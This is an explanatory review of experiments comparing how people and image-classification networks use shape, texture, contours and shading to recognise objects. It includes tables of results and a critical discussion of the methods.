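| Version of the conflict images | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | Named neither |
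|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14 | 52 | 34 |
| Object on a landscape | 55.2% | 32 | 26 | 41 |
| Object on white | 66.3% | 44 | 22 | 34 |
| On white, half size | 87.7% | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| On white, quarter size | 89.1% | 38 | 5 | 57 |

Removing the background texture was enough to reverse the result. Shrinking the object favors shape further because halving its width and height leaves a quarter of the textured area but half the length of the outline, so the outline gains relative to the texture. In the last row, the score reached its highest value even though the network named the shape less often than it did at half size, which is another reason to interpret the score with caution.

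Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks from scratch on artificial images, where they could control the size of each cue exactly. The cues were three shapes, three textures and four colours, and every image in a class contained the same two, such as a plus sign and a patch of bands. They then combined cues from different classes and recorded which class the network named. The more pixels a cue covered, the more often the network named its class. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest cues, the ranking reversed, and at equal sizes the networks favoured neither shape, texture nor colour. The networks named a cue's class less often if the cue varied within that class, resembled a cue of another class, or was missing from some training images.

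*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) used a method from research on how children learn words. Each trial had three pictures: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The network's choice was the picture that produced activity more like the anchor's in the layer just before the category scores. With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 matched by shape in 2% of trials. This rose to about 60% as the background faded to white. Vision transformers, including CLIP's, ended at 70–80%, and a *self-supervised model*, trained on images without category labels, ended near 100%.

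That study's results call for caution because a ResNet-50 with random weights also matched strongly by shape. Objects with matching shapes covered the same pixels, which alone may have made the network's activities similar. Tartaglini and colleagues then moved the objects to random places, and the trained networks still matched by shape more often than by texture. When the shapes and textures were also unfamiliar, the untrained ResNet-50's rate of shape matches fell to about 50%. The trained ResNet-50, vision transformer and CLIP all matched by shape more often than their untrained counterparts, which suggests that training had made them more sensitive to shape, although some models favoured texture when the objects were large.

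The best reply to the background objection is that people saw the same pictures, textured backgrounds included, and named the shape almost every time. The extra texture may have lowered the networks' scores, but it can't explain why people scored so much higher. Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. That would be a difference from human vision, but not quite a preference for texture.

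Geirhos and colleagues also ran a version without background texture, in which they filled a plain silhouette with a texture from another category. The networks still classified more often by texture than by shape, but the bias was weaker. Wolff and Wolff reply that a filled silhouette loses the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes and mouth, which style transfer preserves. This is probably why the two tests give conflicting results. Neither test is neutral, since nobody has established how much texture is a fair match for a given outline, and a white background makes the outline easier to see.

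### Local shapes in the textures

An image of a cat covered in small clocks has the same problem as the picture full of bottles, since a model may answer "clock" because of local shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture cues also include colour and pieces of contour, so the answers cannot be attributed to texture alone. The problem could affect much of the test, because 11 of the 16 categories are manufactured objects.

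Kim and colleagues looked for such leakage by comparing accuracy across categories. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, networks should do well on the shape cue for the categories they recognise from silhouettes and outlines, and their accuracy on the texture cue should not follow this pattern. Accuracy on the shape cue did follow accuracy on outlines, but not on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated somewhat with accuracy on the shape pictures.

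Geirhos and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, noting that their textures can contain local shapes. Their hypothesis concerned global shape, so it matters little whether a network relied on fur or the neck of a bottle, since both are local. This reply seems right, but it narrows the conclusion. The experiment supports the claim that local evidence outweighed overall form in these pictures, but not the popular claim that networks rely on surfaces and don't use contours.

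### How people recognised the cues

The score of 95.9% for people is also open to question, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed an object's form. Someone who had noticed both a cat and elephant skin might have looked for the matching outline. Tartaglini and colleagues raise this possibility, as do Burgert and colleagues, who used written category names in their own experiment with people. But the pictures in that experiment had no conflicting cues, so its result can't show whether the icons affected the score.

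In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed the conflict images to ten more people and told them to ignore the shape and click on the texture. The group's shape bias was still about 70%, by Gavrikov and colleagues' reading of the data. The icons seem unlikely to have produced so many shape answers against explicit instructions, though they might sway someone with no preference. They may still have contributed, because this group used them too.

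There is another explanation for the 70%, which is that people often couldn't tell what the texture was. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of observers who give the same answer and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.72 for the shape cue and 0.29 for the texture cue. If answers spread evenly over 16 categories, 0.29 means that two people would agree on the texture in only about a third of the images.

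People may therefore prefer shape partly because they fail to recognise the texture. That can't explain the networks' preference for texture. They had labelled all the source textures correctly, and ResNet-50 named the texture in about half of the conflict images, compared with 6% expected from guessing. So the low agreement weakens the conclusion about people more than the one about networks.

### REFINED-BIAS

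To avoid these difficulties, Kim and colleagues built a test, REFINED-BIAS, that shows one cue at a time. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images per category. For the shape images, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. People named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.98 for shape and 0.79 for texture.

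The scoring uses the full list of labels. If the correct label for image $i$ is in place $r_i$ of the network's ranking, the network's sensitivity to a cue is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label in first place adds 1 to the sum, one in second place adds 0.5 and one in hundredth place adds 0.01. The shape preference is $S_{\text{shape}} / (S_{\text{shape}} + S_{\text{texture}})$. Reporting both sensitivities with the preference distinguishes a model that handles both cues well from one that handles both badly.

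On these images, ResNet-50 shows almost no preference between shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. CLIP-style models and DINOv2, a self-supervised model, lean towards shape in every version tested, whereas the conflict images gave no consistent result for the CLIP-style models. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained differently, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

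REFINED-BIAS is a better measure of how well a network recognises each cue, but it doesn't measure which cue the network follows when the two conflict, because no image contains both. Its preference score compares outlines of hourglasses with surfaces of strawberries, so it depends on the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues found that adding less distinctive categories made the preferences mixed and statistically insignificant. They validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each kind of training, which is weak evidence where those expectations are disputed.

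### What winning a conflict implies

When a network chooses the texture's category over the shape's, the evidence for the texture's category added more to the scores in that picture, with that much of each cue. A white background can reverse the outcome for the same network, so ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% depends on the images as well as the network. Comparisons on identical images are more reliable, and they show a gap between people and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet that is too wide for any of the objections to explain entirely.

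Classifying one of these images by texture instead of shape doesn't show that a network has no information about the shape. People who were told to name the texture mostly failed, though they can obviously see textures. The result also doesn't show that the architecture can't use shape, since the same ResNet-50 design reached a shape bias of 81% after training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

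Burgert and colleagues also point out that a network can favor a cue without needing it. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph of a leopard, the coat adds 6 to the score for "leopard" and the body adds 4, while every other category stays near zero. In a conflict image that put the leopard's coat on another animal's body, the network would choose "leopard" if the cues kept similar weights. But if the coat were removed from the original photograph, "leopard" would still have the highest score. A network can therefore answer by texture in nearly every conflict and still lose little accuracy without it. *Reliance*, the accuracy that a network loses when a cue disappears, must be measured separately. When Burgert and colleagues measured it, ResNet-50 depended much less on texture than its shape bias would suggest.

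## Tests that remove one cue at a time

Researchers can test how much a network needs a cue by removing it from ordinary photographs and counting how many the network still labels correctly. This avoids a weakness of shape bias as a measure. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that shape bias also rises when a network merely gets worse at using texture. However, no known operation removes all of one cue and nothing else, so interpreting the results depends on what the altered photographs still contain.

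### Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 broad categories such as dog, bird and knife, and made four altered versions of each. For the first, they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. This destroys the global shape, but each piece is about 75 pixels wide, so a head or a paw often stays whole. For the second, they used a 6-by-6 grid, whose 37-pixel pieces also cut through the parts and disrupt local shape. For the third, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

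The fourth is meant to remove texture and keep shape. It uses a bilateral filter, which replaces the colour $I(p)$ of each pixel with a weighted average of the colours around it:

$$\hat I(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\, I(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}, \qquad w(p,q) = e^{-\lVert p-q\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-\lVert I(p)-I(q)\rVert^2/2\sigma_c^2}$$

The first factor of the weight shrinks with distance and the second with difference in colour. Within a Samoyed's coat, neighbouring pixels are all whitish, so they blend and the strands of fur disappear. Where the white back meets a dark hedge, pixels on the far side of the edge get less weight, so the outline stays fairly sharp.

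Twenty people viewed the pictures, each shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by a noise pattern. After each one, they clicked on one of 16 written category names or on "not clear". Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so four people judged each version. Twelve networks classified the same pictures. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and seven of the networks retained. DeiT is a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet.

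| Observer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
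| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP with a transformer encoder | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture and nearly three quarters when the photograph was cut into 36 shuffled pieces. The shuffled pieces still contain all of the fur, so a network that simply added up patches of fur should have classified them well. This result counts against the stronger form of the texture hypothesis. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, with far more passes through the data and heavier distortion of the training photographs, more than doubled the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 design retained. CLIP came within about three points of people in every condition.

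People named the shape in 96% of cue-conflict images, yet they lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when the global shape was disrupted by shuffling the photograph in nine pieces. They coped because a 75-pixel piece can contain a whole face. A small loss therefore shows that the remaining cues were sufficient, but not which cue the observer would follow if the cues disagreed.

Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. A network had to give the category a probability above 50% for its answer to count, whereas people only had to pick a name. When Burgert and colleagues counted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 rose from 28% to 36% on the 36-piece pictures, and ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, about level with people.

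### Whether the losses are comparable

The comparison between a fifth and three quarters isn't fair, because the shuffling removed a larger share of the shape than the filter did of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and by the energy in fine detail. Averaged over these two measures, a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture. They measured shape by comparing the edges in the altered picture with those at the same positions in the original, and the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape.

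The shape measure probably exaggerates the damage, though, because it compares edges position by position. A piece showing an intact eye counts as having lost its shape if it has moved to another corner. The two percentages are also on different scales, with no obvious way to convert between them. A stronger filter doesn't solve the problem either. Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour, left only 35% of the texture but reduced the shape score to 66%, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter.

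Burgert and colleagues mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, adding others only where a category had too few. In such photographs the correct category scores far above the others, so a network can lose a lot of evidence before its answer changes. The categories are also broad, so a network that mistakes a Samoyed for a Pomeranian still gets "dog" right.

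A second analysis avoids both problems by covering all 1,000 ImageNet categories. On average, a ResNet-50 retained 62% of its accuracy per category after smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Removing half the texture therefore reduced accuracy by 38%, compared with 20% in the first analysis. Shuffling still did more damage than smoothing, and 88% of the categories depended more on local shape than on texture by this measure. Zebra, corn and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape, as expected given their distinctive surfaces. Alligators, stingrays and bath towels were among the categories most dependent on texture.

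The title *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* is therefore stronger than the paper's evidence. The tests show that ResNet-50 makes heavy use of something that shuffling destroys and that patches of surface can't replace. They don't show that it needs shape more than texture in general, because nobody has removed equal amounts of each. "Biased" also usually refers to what a model does when shape and texture conflict, which these tests don't measure.

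### How texture can win a conflict without being needed

A simple model makes it clear why the two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph the shape adds $S$ to the score of the correct category and the texture adds $T$, while the strongest rival category has a score of $R$. If a filter leaves a fraction $\rho$ of the texture, the network still answers correctly as long as

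$$S + \rho T > R$$

In a cue-conflict image, the model chooses the texture's category if $T > S$. Both conditions can easily hold at once, because the first compares the shape and the leftover texture with a rival category that may have little evidence for it, while the second compares the shape with a full-strength texture from another category.

The earlier leopard, whose coat adds 6 to the score and whose body adds 4, is such a case as long as every rival scores below 4. In a harder photograph with $S = 2$, $T = 6$ and $R = 3$, the network would need some of the texture. A filter that leaves 52% of the texture would hide this need, because the score would be 2 + 3.12 = 5.12, still well above 3. The score would fall below the rival's only if the filter left less than a sixth of the texture. An incomplete filter and an easy set of photographs both lower measured reliance on texture, because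 each leaves a wide margin between the correct category and the next.

Real networks don't add up cues this neatly, and smoothing a coat lowers the scores of other furry animals as well. But the model shows that Burgert and colleagues' results don't contradict those of the cue-conflict experiment.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

How much a network needs each cue also depends on what it has to tell apart. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. Since the collections differ in their number of categories, they rescaled the accuracies so that 0 stands for guessing and 1 for the accuracy on unaltered images:

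$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

On ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, since colour helps with diagnosis in images such as those of stained tissue and skin lesions. The chest X-rays were an exception because they were already grey. Smoothing greatly reduced accuracy on all the satellite and aerial collections, probably because pattern is much of what distinguishes a field from a residential area.

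The architecture was the same in every case, so it can't account for these differences. The filter may have removed small shapes as well as texture, though, because it blurs anything small. Cars and trees seen from above may be small enough to disappear along with the grass. When the satellite networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, they depended somewhat more on shape, and removing texture or colour did up to 20% less damage.

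### Silhouettes, tiled objects and crosses

Shuffled photographs keep the colours, the surfaces and many of the parts. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University and their colleagues tested the overall outline alone in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. Some of the pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed an isolated texture, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. A third kind was filled with many small copies of objects, which preserved their inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

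The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color quotes He as saying that no network fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Models trained on images and text were closer to people in general, but cash.ch reports that they lost this advantage when the overall form was disrupted or had to be judged by itself.

This qualifies CLIP's near-human scores in the shuffling test. A photograph cut into 36 pieces still shows colour, fur and perhaps an eye, and a model that uses these well can score about as well as people, but a silhouette shows none of them. The press accounts give no accuracies, so it is unclear whether the models fell just short of the human level on silhouettes or far below it.

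In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed. The networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail, as the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) also reported. These answers resemble the earlier finding that dots lead to "bib", but this time a correct label was available and the outline indicated it. The crosses remove the animal's own texture and also add evidence for something else. The failures therefore show how easily a pattern can override an outline, but they are weaker evidence about how well a network would recognize the same outline if it were empty.

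### Fragmented contours

A network that fails on silhouettes might still recognise an object from a line drawing, which also shows the contours inside its outline. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* by breaking the lines into fragments. People can recognise a drawing of a pan when most of its contour is missing because they join the remaining fragments into a continuous form, a process called contour integration.

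The team started from photographs of 48 everyday objects, four in each of 12 categories such as banana, boot and sewing machine. A program extracted the contours and placed marks along them at nine densities, from 12% to 100% of the number that would fit without overlapping. The marks were short line segments that followed the contour in one set of pictures and round dots in the other. Fifty people took part, 25 for each set. They saw each picture in their set for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

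The first participants saw the sparsest pictures first, so they could have learned the objects as the pictures filled in. To check this, the team showed ten new people only the densest version, along with the complete drawings and photographs. The new people did as well as the first group.

The study covered 1,038 models. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 621 of them directly, by converting their ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. They also gave all the models a second chance by training a new last layer for each condition on 120 fragmented images of other objects. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of marks. For people, the best-fitting line was

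$$\text{accuracy} = 0.29 \ln x - 0.51$$

where $x$ is the percentage of marks. The table gives the values of this line and of the corresponding lines for the models that other researchers had already trained.

| Observer | 12% of marks | 35% of marks | 100% of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Models tested directly | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| Models with a new last layer | 25% | 35% | 44% |

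When tested directly, most models did little better than guessing. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, was the one large exception and came close to people. Lonnqvist and colleagues also describe the models with a new last layer as barely above chance. That seems too harsh, since their own line gives these models 35% where people get 52%. These models did about as well as people at the lowest density, but fell behind at higher densities because extra marks helped them much less than they helped people. Complete contours were easy for people and most models, although *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models did poorly even on those.

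The best predictor of a model's accuracy was the number of images in its training set, with a correlation of 0.81. Only models trained on around five billion images approached human accuracy. People did better with segments than with dots, and so did the models, but by a smaller margin. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this margin integration bias. Models with a larger integration bias did better overall. The bias also grew with the size of the training set, so the researchers argue that networks can learn contour integration from data and don't need special wiring for it.

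Kayyam (2026) argues the opposite in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, claiming that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information flows only from input to output, comes from their architecture and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. The fragment test offers little support for this. Averaged over all conditions, including unaltered photographs, the best ConvNeXt reached 55% and the best vision transformer 54%, compared with a human average of 59%. Kayyam's claim could still hold for the arrangement of parts, because these scores come from models with a new last layer and recognising a pan from its contours doesn't require every kind of global shape.

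Correlations across models can't show that joining contours makes a model good at this task, because larger collections of images also tend to include more drawings, logos and diagrams, which would make fragmented drawings more familiar. To test the cause more directly, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small networks, ResNet-18s, on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of the same photographs. The networks got better at fragments and slightly worse at colour photographs. Their shape bias rose above that of a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles. Adding unbroken contour drawings to the training had almost no such effect, so the benefit didn't come just from training on grey line images.

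The paper concludes that contour integration leads to shape bias. This is less certain because training on dots, which have no direction to follow, was enough to raise shape bias above that of the network trained on repainted photographs. Perhaps any training that forces a network to collect evidence from scattered marks has this effect.

### Shading and shadows

Shading and shadows convey form, as outlines and contours do. An elephant's round belly is lighter on the side facing the light, and its trunk casts a shadow on the chest behind it. These cues are hard to separate from texture in a photograph because both are differences in brightness. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided this problem by starting from computer models of objects.

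One test uses renderings of 100 white objects from ten categories, such as elephants, butterflies and mugs, each seen from 12 directions against a black background. Multiplying the brightness of each rendering by a picture of a texture gives, for example, an elephant with the surface of a butterfly's wing and the elephant's own shading. A flat version fills the same silhouette with the texture but leaves out the shading. The two versions have identical outlines and surface patterns, so any difference in the answers comes from shading and shadows.

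| Observer and task | Flat | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, answers naming the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks, answers naming the texture | 27% | 19% |
| People asked to name the shape | 87% | 92% |

The network figures are averages over three ResNet-50s, each trained differently, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. All five networks named the shape more often than the texture when the pictures were shaded, and only Swin favoured texture when they were flat. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the flat pictures and 69% on the shaded ones, compared with about 22% on the original cue-conflict images. The black background probably explains much of this difference, which would be consistent with the earlier experiments with white backgrounds.

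People still did far better than the networks. Their task was easier to understand because they were told which cue to name, but the networks named either cue in only 62% of the flat pictures. Even if all those answers had counted as correct shapes, the networks would have scored well below people's 87%.

Cutler and colleagues then tested whether observers use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form. If they do, shading should help most with unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, where the outline reveals little. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% on unusual views, but on typical views they scored 95% with or without it. The networks gained more on typical views than on unusual ones, with average gains of 12 and 8 points. Cutler and colleagues infer that networks treat shading as another surface cue, which helps when the picture resembles something in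 the training photographs.

The inference is plausible, but the human evidence for it is incomplete. People already scored 95% on typical views, which left almost no room for shading to help, so the contrast between views may partly reflect how easy the typical ones were. The networks' result is more informative because they had plenty of room to improve on both kinds of view. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they reconstruct an object's form from its shading.

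### Unfamiliar images as a rival explanation

Networks hardly ever see shuffled photographs, crosses or broken contours in training. A network might therefore fail on them because it needed the missing cue or because the picture was unfamiliar, and a fall in accuracy looks the same in both cases.

The objection is particularly serious for shuffling, because cutting a photograph into squares and rearranging them creates new edges wherever two pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying the seams of the shuffled picture, as strips two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled photograph. The table shows the accuracy the networks retained.

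| Network | 4-by-4 grid, seams only | 4-by-4 grid, shuffled | 8-by-8 grid, seams only | 8-by-8 grid, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

With the finer grid, the seams alone lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 46 points, about half of what it lost to shuffling. With the coarser grid, they accounted for 13 of the 16 points that the modern ResNet-50 lost. Some of this is a real loss of local shape, since a seam can interrupt a contour. But the effect of the seams means that the 72% loss in the main experiment overstates how much ResNet-50 depends on local shape. ConvNeXtV2 gives the best evidence that unfamiliar seams don't explain all of the loss from shuffling, because they barely lowered its accuracy and it still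 lost 65% of its accuracy when the pieces moved.

Familiarity may also explain part of the benefit of modern training. Many recent recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph onto another and so trains networks to handle abrupt straight edges. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, four of the eight convolutional networks used CutMix. Those four retained 44% to 65% of their accuracy on the 36-piece pictures, while the other four retained 22% to 42%. Burgert and colleagues warn that such similarities between training and test could affect their results, but the networks differ in many other ways, so CutMix may not be the cause.

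The objection also predicts roughly the same ranking as their conclusion. Greyscale and slightly blurred photographs are common, whereas photographs cut into 36 shuffled squares are rare. If strangeness alone caused the losses, greyscale should do the least damage, smoothing more, and fine shuffling by far the most. ResNet-50's losses follow that order.

Cutler and colleagues found that the effect of training on stylized photographs depended on how the test images were made. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in artistic styles had raised its shape bias to 81% on the original cue-conflict images, which a similar repainting algorithm had produced. On Cutler and colleagues' flat pictures, made without style transfer, the same kind of training raised shape bias only from 56% to 58%. The training had apparently adapted the network to repainted pictures more than it had increased its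 reliance on shape.

People are a natural control because they had not trained on shuffled photographs or crosses either. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because anyone who has looked at cartoons, shadows and animals behind bushes has had practice with incomplete objects. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that this practice partly explains their results, since photographers usually avoid having anything in front of the subject, so models trained on photographs see fewer partly hidden objects. If they are right, the human advantage comes at least partly from better training data.

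Training a network on altered pictures can make them familiar. But if all the weights can change, the network may learn to use cues it ignored before, and the test then measures what it could learn rather than what it had learned. Retraining only the last layer is a compromise, because the features stay fixed and only their influence on the answer changes. This raised the contour models' accuracy at the highest density of marks from 15% to 44%, still short of 83%. The improvement suggests that poorly matched weights in the last layer caused part of their failure.

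The effect was much greater for ViT. Cutler and colleagues retrained its last layer on their shaded pictures, and the share that it classified by shape rose from 62% to 98%. The share reached 83% on the flat pictures, which were not used in this training. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the training and test pictures showed the same 100 objects and the network had only ten categories to choose from. Still, they are hard to explain unless ViT's features already contained a good deal of information about shape.

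Shuffling also has a problem that retraining can't fix, because the shuffled image is no longer a picture of anything. A fairer test of arrangement would use pieces that form one recognisable object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* bases its Configural Shape Score on this kind of test.

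## Tests that rearrange an object's parts

A network that detects a trunk, a tusk and a large ear can label a photograph "elephant" without registering where those parts are. It will nearly always be right, because elephants in photographs have their parts in the usual places. To find out whether a network registers the arrangement, researchers have to rearrange the parts while keeping them recognisable. Baker and colleagues did this in 2018 in the last of five experiments, after the first four had narrowed down what kind of shape information the networks could be using.

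### Silhouettes, glass figurines and outlines

For the first experiment, the team collected 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the texture of something else, such as a teapot with a golf ball's dimples or a camel with a zebra's stripes. VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, then chose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its top choices were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", in that order. The shape bias, which excludes the 31 answers that matched neither, would be 56% (5 of 9).

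The averages hide a large difference between the two kinds of object.

| VGG-19's answers | Manufactured objects | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Shape category among the top five | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Texture category among the top five | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Mean probability of the shape category | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Mean probability of the texture category | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Shape category more probable than texture category | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

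Baker and colleagues considered three explanations. The first two, that manufactured objects vary in their surfaces and that animals vary in their outlines, resemble Khurshudov's points about sofas and leopards. The third is that the network uses only local shape, which would help far more with objects than with animals. The claw distinguishes a hammer from other tools with a handle, but four-legged animals differ mostly in their proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body.

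The next two experiments removed the normal surface of an animal or object. In one, AlexNet and VGG-19 classified photographs of 20 glass figurines. Neither network's first choice was ever right, and VGG-19 had the right category among its top five only for a shark and a grand piano. It labelled a glass goose "web site", an otter "oxygen mask" and a polar bear "can opener". Many of the other answers were glass or metal kitchenware, probably because of the figurines' material. The team then tried five more glass pianos with much the same overall shape as the first. VGG-19 missed all of them, so it had not relied on that shape to recognise the first piano.

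Glass has its own misleading texture, so the third experiment used 40 outlines with nothing inside or around them. Neither network ranked the correct category first for any of them. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top two answers for 14 outlines and "corkscrew" for 10. People see a closed line as the edge of a solid object, but a convolutional network has no obvious way to assign the line to the region it encloses. Answers such as "hook" and "safety pin" are what one would expect if the network treated the black line itself as the object.

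VGG-19 did much better on solid black silhouettes. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs develop a humanlike sensitivity to shape, and had found about 40% accuracy on silhouettes. In the fourth experiment, VGG-19 put the right category first for 12 of the 40 silhouettes and in its top five for 20, which it could hardly have done without some information about shape. But the top-five count fell to 7 with white figures on black and to 9 with red figures on white. Coloring the cannon red brought "fire engine" into the top five.

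VGG-19's mistakes on black silhouettes were more informative than its successes. One silhouette showed a bear with a contour made mostly of straight lines. People recognised it at once, but the network's answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which resemble the silhouette only in having straight edges. It also mistook an electric guitar for a shovel or a hatchet. Baker and colleagues concluded that the network was responding to short stretches of contour rather than to how they fit together, and they designed the fifth experiment to test this.

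### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

Researchers made two altered versions of six silhouettes: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. VGG-19 had classified all six originals correctly, meaning that the right label was among its top five. One version rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. The other left the parts in place and gave the whole outline a sawtooth edge. Ten people viewed each set, mixed with intact silhouettes of other objects. They saw each picture for one second and wrote down what they had seen.

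| Silhouettes | People, correct after one second | VGG-19, correct category in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 6 of 6 |
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 5 of 6 |
| Jagged edge | 92% | 0 of 6 |

The intact silhouettes in the human column are the 24 other objects shown alongside the scrambled ones. The paper's text gives 23% for the rearranged silhouettes, but its abstract gives 28%, which matches the average of its results for the single objects. VGG-19 missed only one scrambled object, the shirt, which it classified as "sweatshirt". People recognised only 37% of the scrambled objects, even with unlimited time.

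Scrambling the silhouette changed the network's probabilities more than its labels. On average, the correct category was 2.3 times as probable for the intact silhouette as for the scrambled one. Either the network made some use of the parts' arrangement, or the cutting had damaged some local contours. The jagged edge lowered the probability far more, with a corresponding ratio of 59.

People may have scored low on scrambled objects partly because they were unwilling to write the name of the whole object. One participant described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, and all of them remarked that the scrambled things weren't real examples of the object. A person can answer "pieces of a violin", but VGG-19 has no category for that, so "violin" is the closest label it can give. The network was also allowed five guesses, while each person had one.

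The sawtooth edge has a different problem because it adds a cue as well as removing one. VGG-19 often labeled the silhouettes as poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, presumably because the teeth looked like curly fur. As with the outlines filled with crosses, a network could have registered the global shape and still classified the image by the stronger local evidence. The experiment therefore shows that local contours dominated VGG-19's labels. It is weaker support for the paper's broader conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape at all, because it used only six silhouettes and one network's labels.

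In a later experiment that avoided strange-looking objects, the same group trained networks to tell squares from circles, then tested them on squares whose sides were chains of little curves (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*). The networks classified these as circles, and they classified circles made of little corners as squares. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 all behaved in roughly this way, whether training changed all of their weights or only the last layer's. This test separates local from global shape more cleanly than the sawtooth edge does, because "square" and "circle" are both available answers and the image contains evidence for each. But plain squares have straight sides and corners as well as a square layout, so the networks could learn the training task without using the layout.

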